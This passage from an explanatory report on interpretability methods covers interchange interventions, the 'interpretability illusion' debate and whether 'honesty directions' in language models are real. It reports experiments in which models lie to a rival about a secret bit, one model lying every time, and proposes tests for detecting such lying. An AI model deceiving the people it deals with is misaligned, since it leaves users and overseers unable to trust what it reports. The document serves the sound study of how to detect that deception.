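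We can also swap the value along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a mixture of the first two entries. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the true variable would produce the same output, even though this direction doesn't include the entry that normally carries the signal. The first entry differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds part of that difference to the second entry, which changes the output.

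The value along the direction came from a real run, but the combination (3, 2, 1) never occurs without intervention. Emneby and colleagues say they limited this risk in their experiment by copying only values that the source run had produced. That rules out extreme values, but this example shows that it can't rule out unnatural combinations.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that the model does this partly by tracking the position of the repeated name, and that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues still used alignment search to look for the position there, and compared the result with a direction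 in the residual stream. The figures show the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Multilayer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

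Here the idle part is whatever has no effect on the next step. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted only the three attention heads mainly responsible for choosing the name as the next step. In the perceptron, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the idle part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The perceptron therefore doesn't normally pass on this information, although a swap inside it can make it do so. Testing on new names and sentences hadn't exposed the problem, because the false pathway worked on those too. In the residual stream, the effect remained both when they removed the idle part and when they swapped the whole activation.

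*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. The paper attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions.

The first point is right about the copying network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer puts the mixed direction in the place of the faithful one and turns the other two into an idle direction and a dormant one. Which direction is genuine therefore depends on how one describes the layer. The perceptron result is harder to explain away, because swapping the whole activation doesn't depend on any choice of directions, and it failed to produce the effect.

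Most honesty directions are in the residual stream, which makes them less vulnerable to this objection. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no part of it after layer 8 that all later components ignore. Directions fitted inside attention heads or perceptrons need more checking. In either case, a researcher can test for the problem by copying in the whole activation from an honest run on the same question. If that doesn't make the model honest but swapping only the value along the direction does, the direction probably works through a dormant pathway.

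### Maps that fit any algorithm

Another objection concerns the map τ, which alignment search usually restricts to rotations, though causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. If a network solves a task, is large enough to hold a given algorithm for that task, and loses almost no information from one layer to the next, then some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. So if any map is acceptable, the network implements every such algorithm, and a perfect interchange score doesn't show which one it really uses.

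For example, suppose that at some layer a network stores only its belief *b* and its coming answer *a*, each coded as +1 or −1, and the later layers read only *a*. We can describe the same information as *b* and the product *ab*, since multiplying *ab* by *b* gives *a* back. The product is +1 when the answer matches the belief and −1 when it doesn't, so under this description the network appears to have an honesty variable. Setting *ab* to +1 while keeping *b* fixed makes the answer equal to the belief. In the Tokyo example, this gives "yes" from both sources, so the network passes the two-source test even though no later layer reads honesty.

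Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. Even a strange map gives a researcher control over the network, and they think that is enough for the network to implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. People nearly always want an explanation that predicts how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. A map that doesn't match how the network works is unlikely to predict this, because nothing ensures that it will hold for new inputs.

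Some evidence supports their view. Sutter and colleagues proved that the required maps exist but found them very hard to identify. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps to locate variables in language models. Locating these variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as checking whether a price falls in a given range when the currency changes.

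This defence is persuasive, but even if it is right, a perfect score on one set of inputs doesn't show that a variable is real in a strong sense. The objection is weaker for an honesty direction because a direction is linear by definition, and no linear map can turn *b* and *a* into *ab*. Linear searches can still overfit, though, as the results on random networks showed. The natural remedy is to fit the direction on one kind of lie and test swaps on another kind without refitting.

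The defence also helps with imperfect scores. Suppose swaps along a direction produce the predicted answer 90% of the time. We could say that the direction represents honesty but is sometimes wrong, or that it perfectly represents a more complicated property, honesty with a list of exceptions. The second description fits the tested cases better. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler one may still explain more, partly because simpler algorithms are likely to predict better. They add that we can say a network misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description for such reasons.

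### Whether anyone has tested honesty this way

None of the honesty experiments discussed so far includes the full two-source test, and possibly no published experiment does. Marks and Tegmark swapped whole activations between prompts about true and false statements, but their experiment didn't involve lying. Jayabahu steered along directions and removed them in the ally and rival game, but didn't swap values between runs.

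That game would suit the test well. In the base run, the secret bit is 1, a rival asks for it, and the model reports 0. In both source runs an ally asks, and the bit is 1 in source 1 and 0 in source 2. Swapping in the honesty value from either source should make the model report 1. Swapping in the secret bit should make it report 0 with source 1 and 1 with source 2, while swapping in the answer should make it report 1 with source 1 and 0 with source 2. Because the code that turns bits into letters changes between trials, the researcher could also tell whether the swap carried over the reported bit or just a letter. One of Jayabahu's models lied to every rival, so an effect would be easy to see.

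Even after a positive result, the direction might only record whether the user is an ally. The researcher could test this by taking the source value from a very different setting, such as a sales chat where the model admits that a product is out of stock. If that value also made the model tell the truth to a rival, a record of who is an ally couldn't explain the result.
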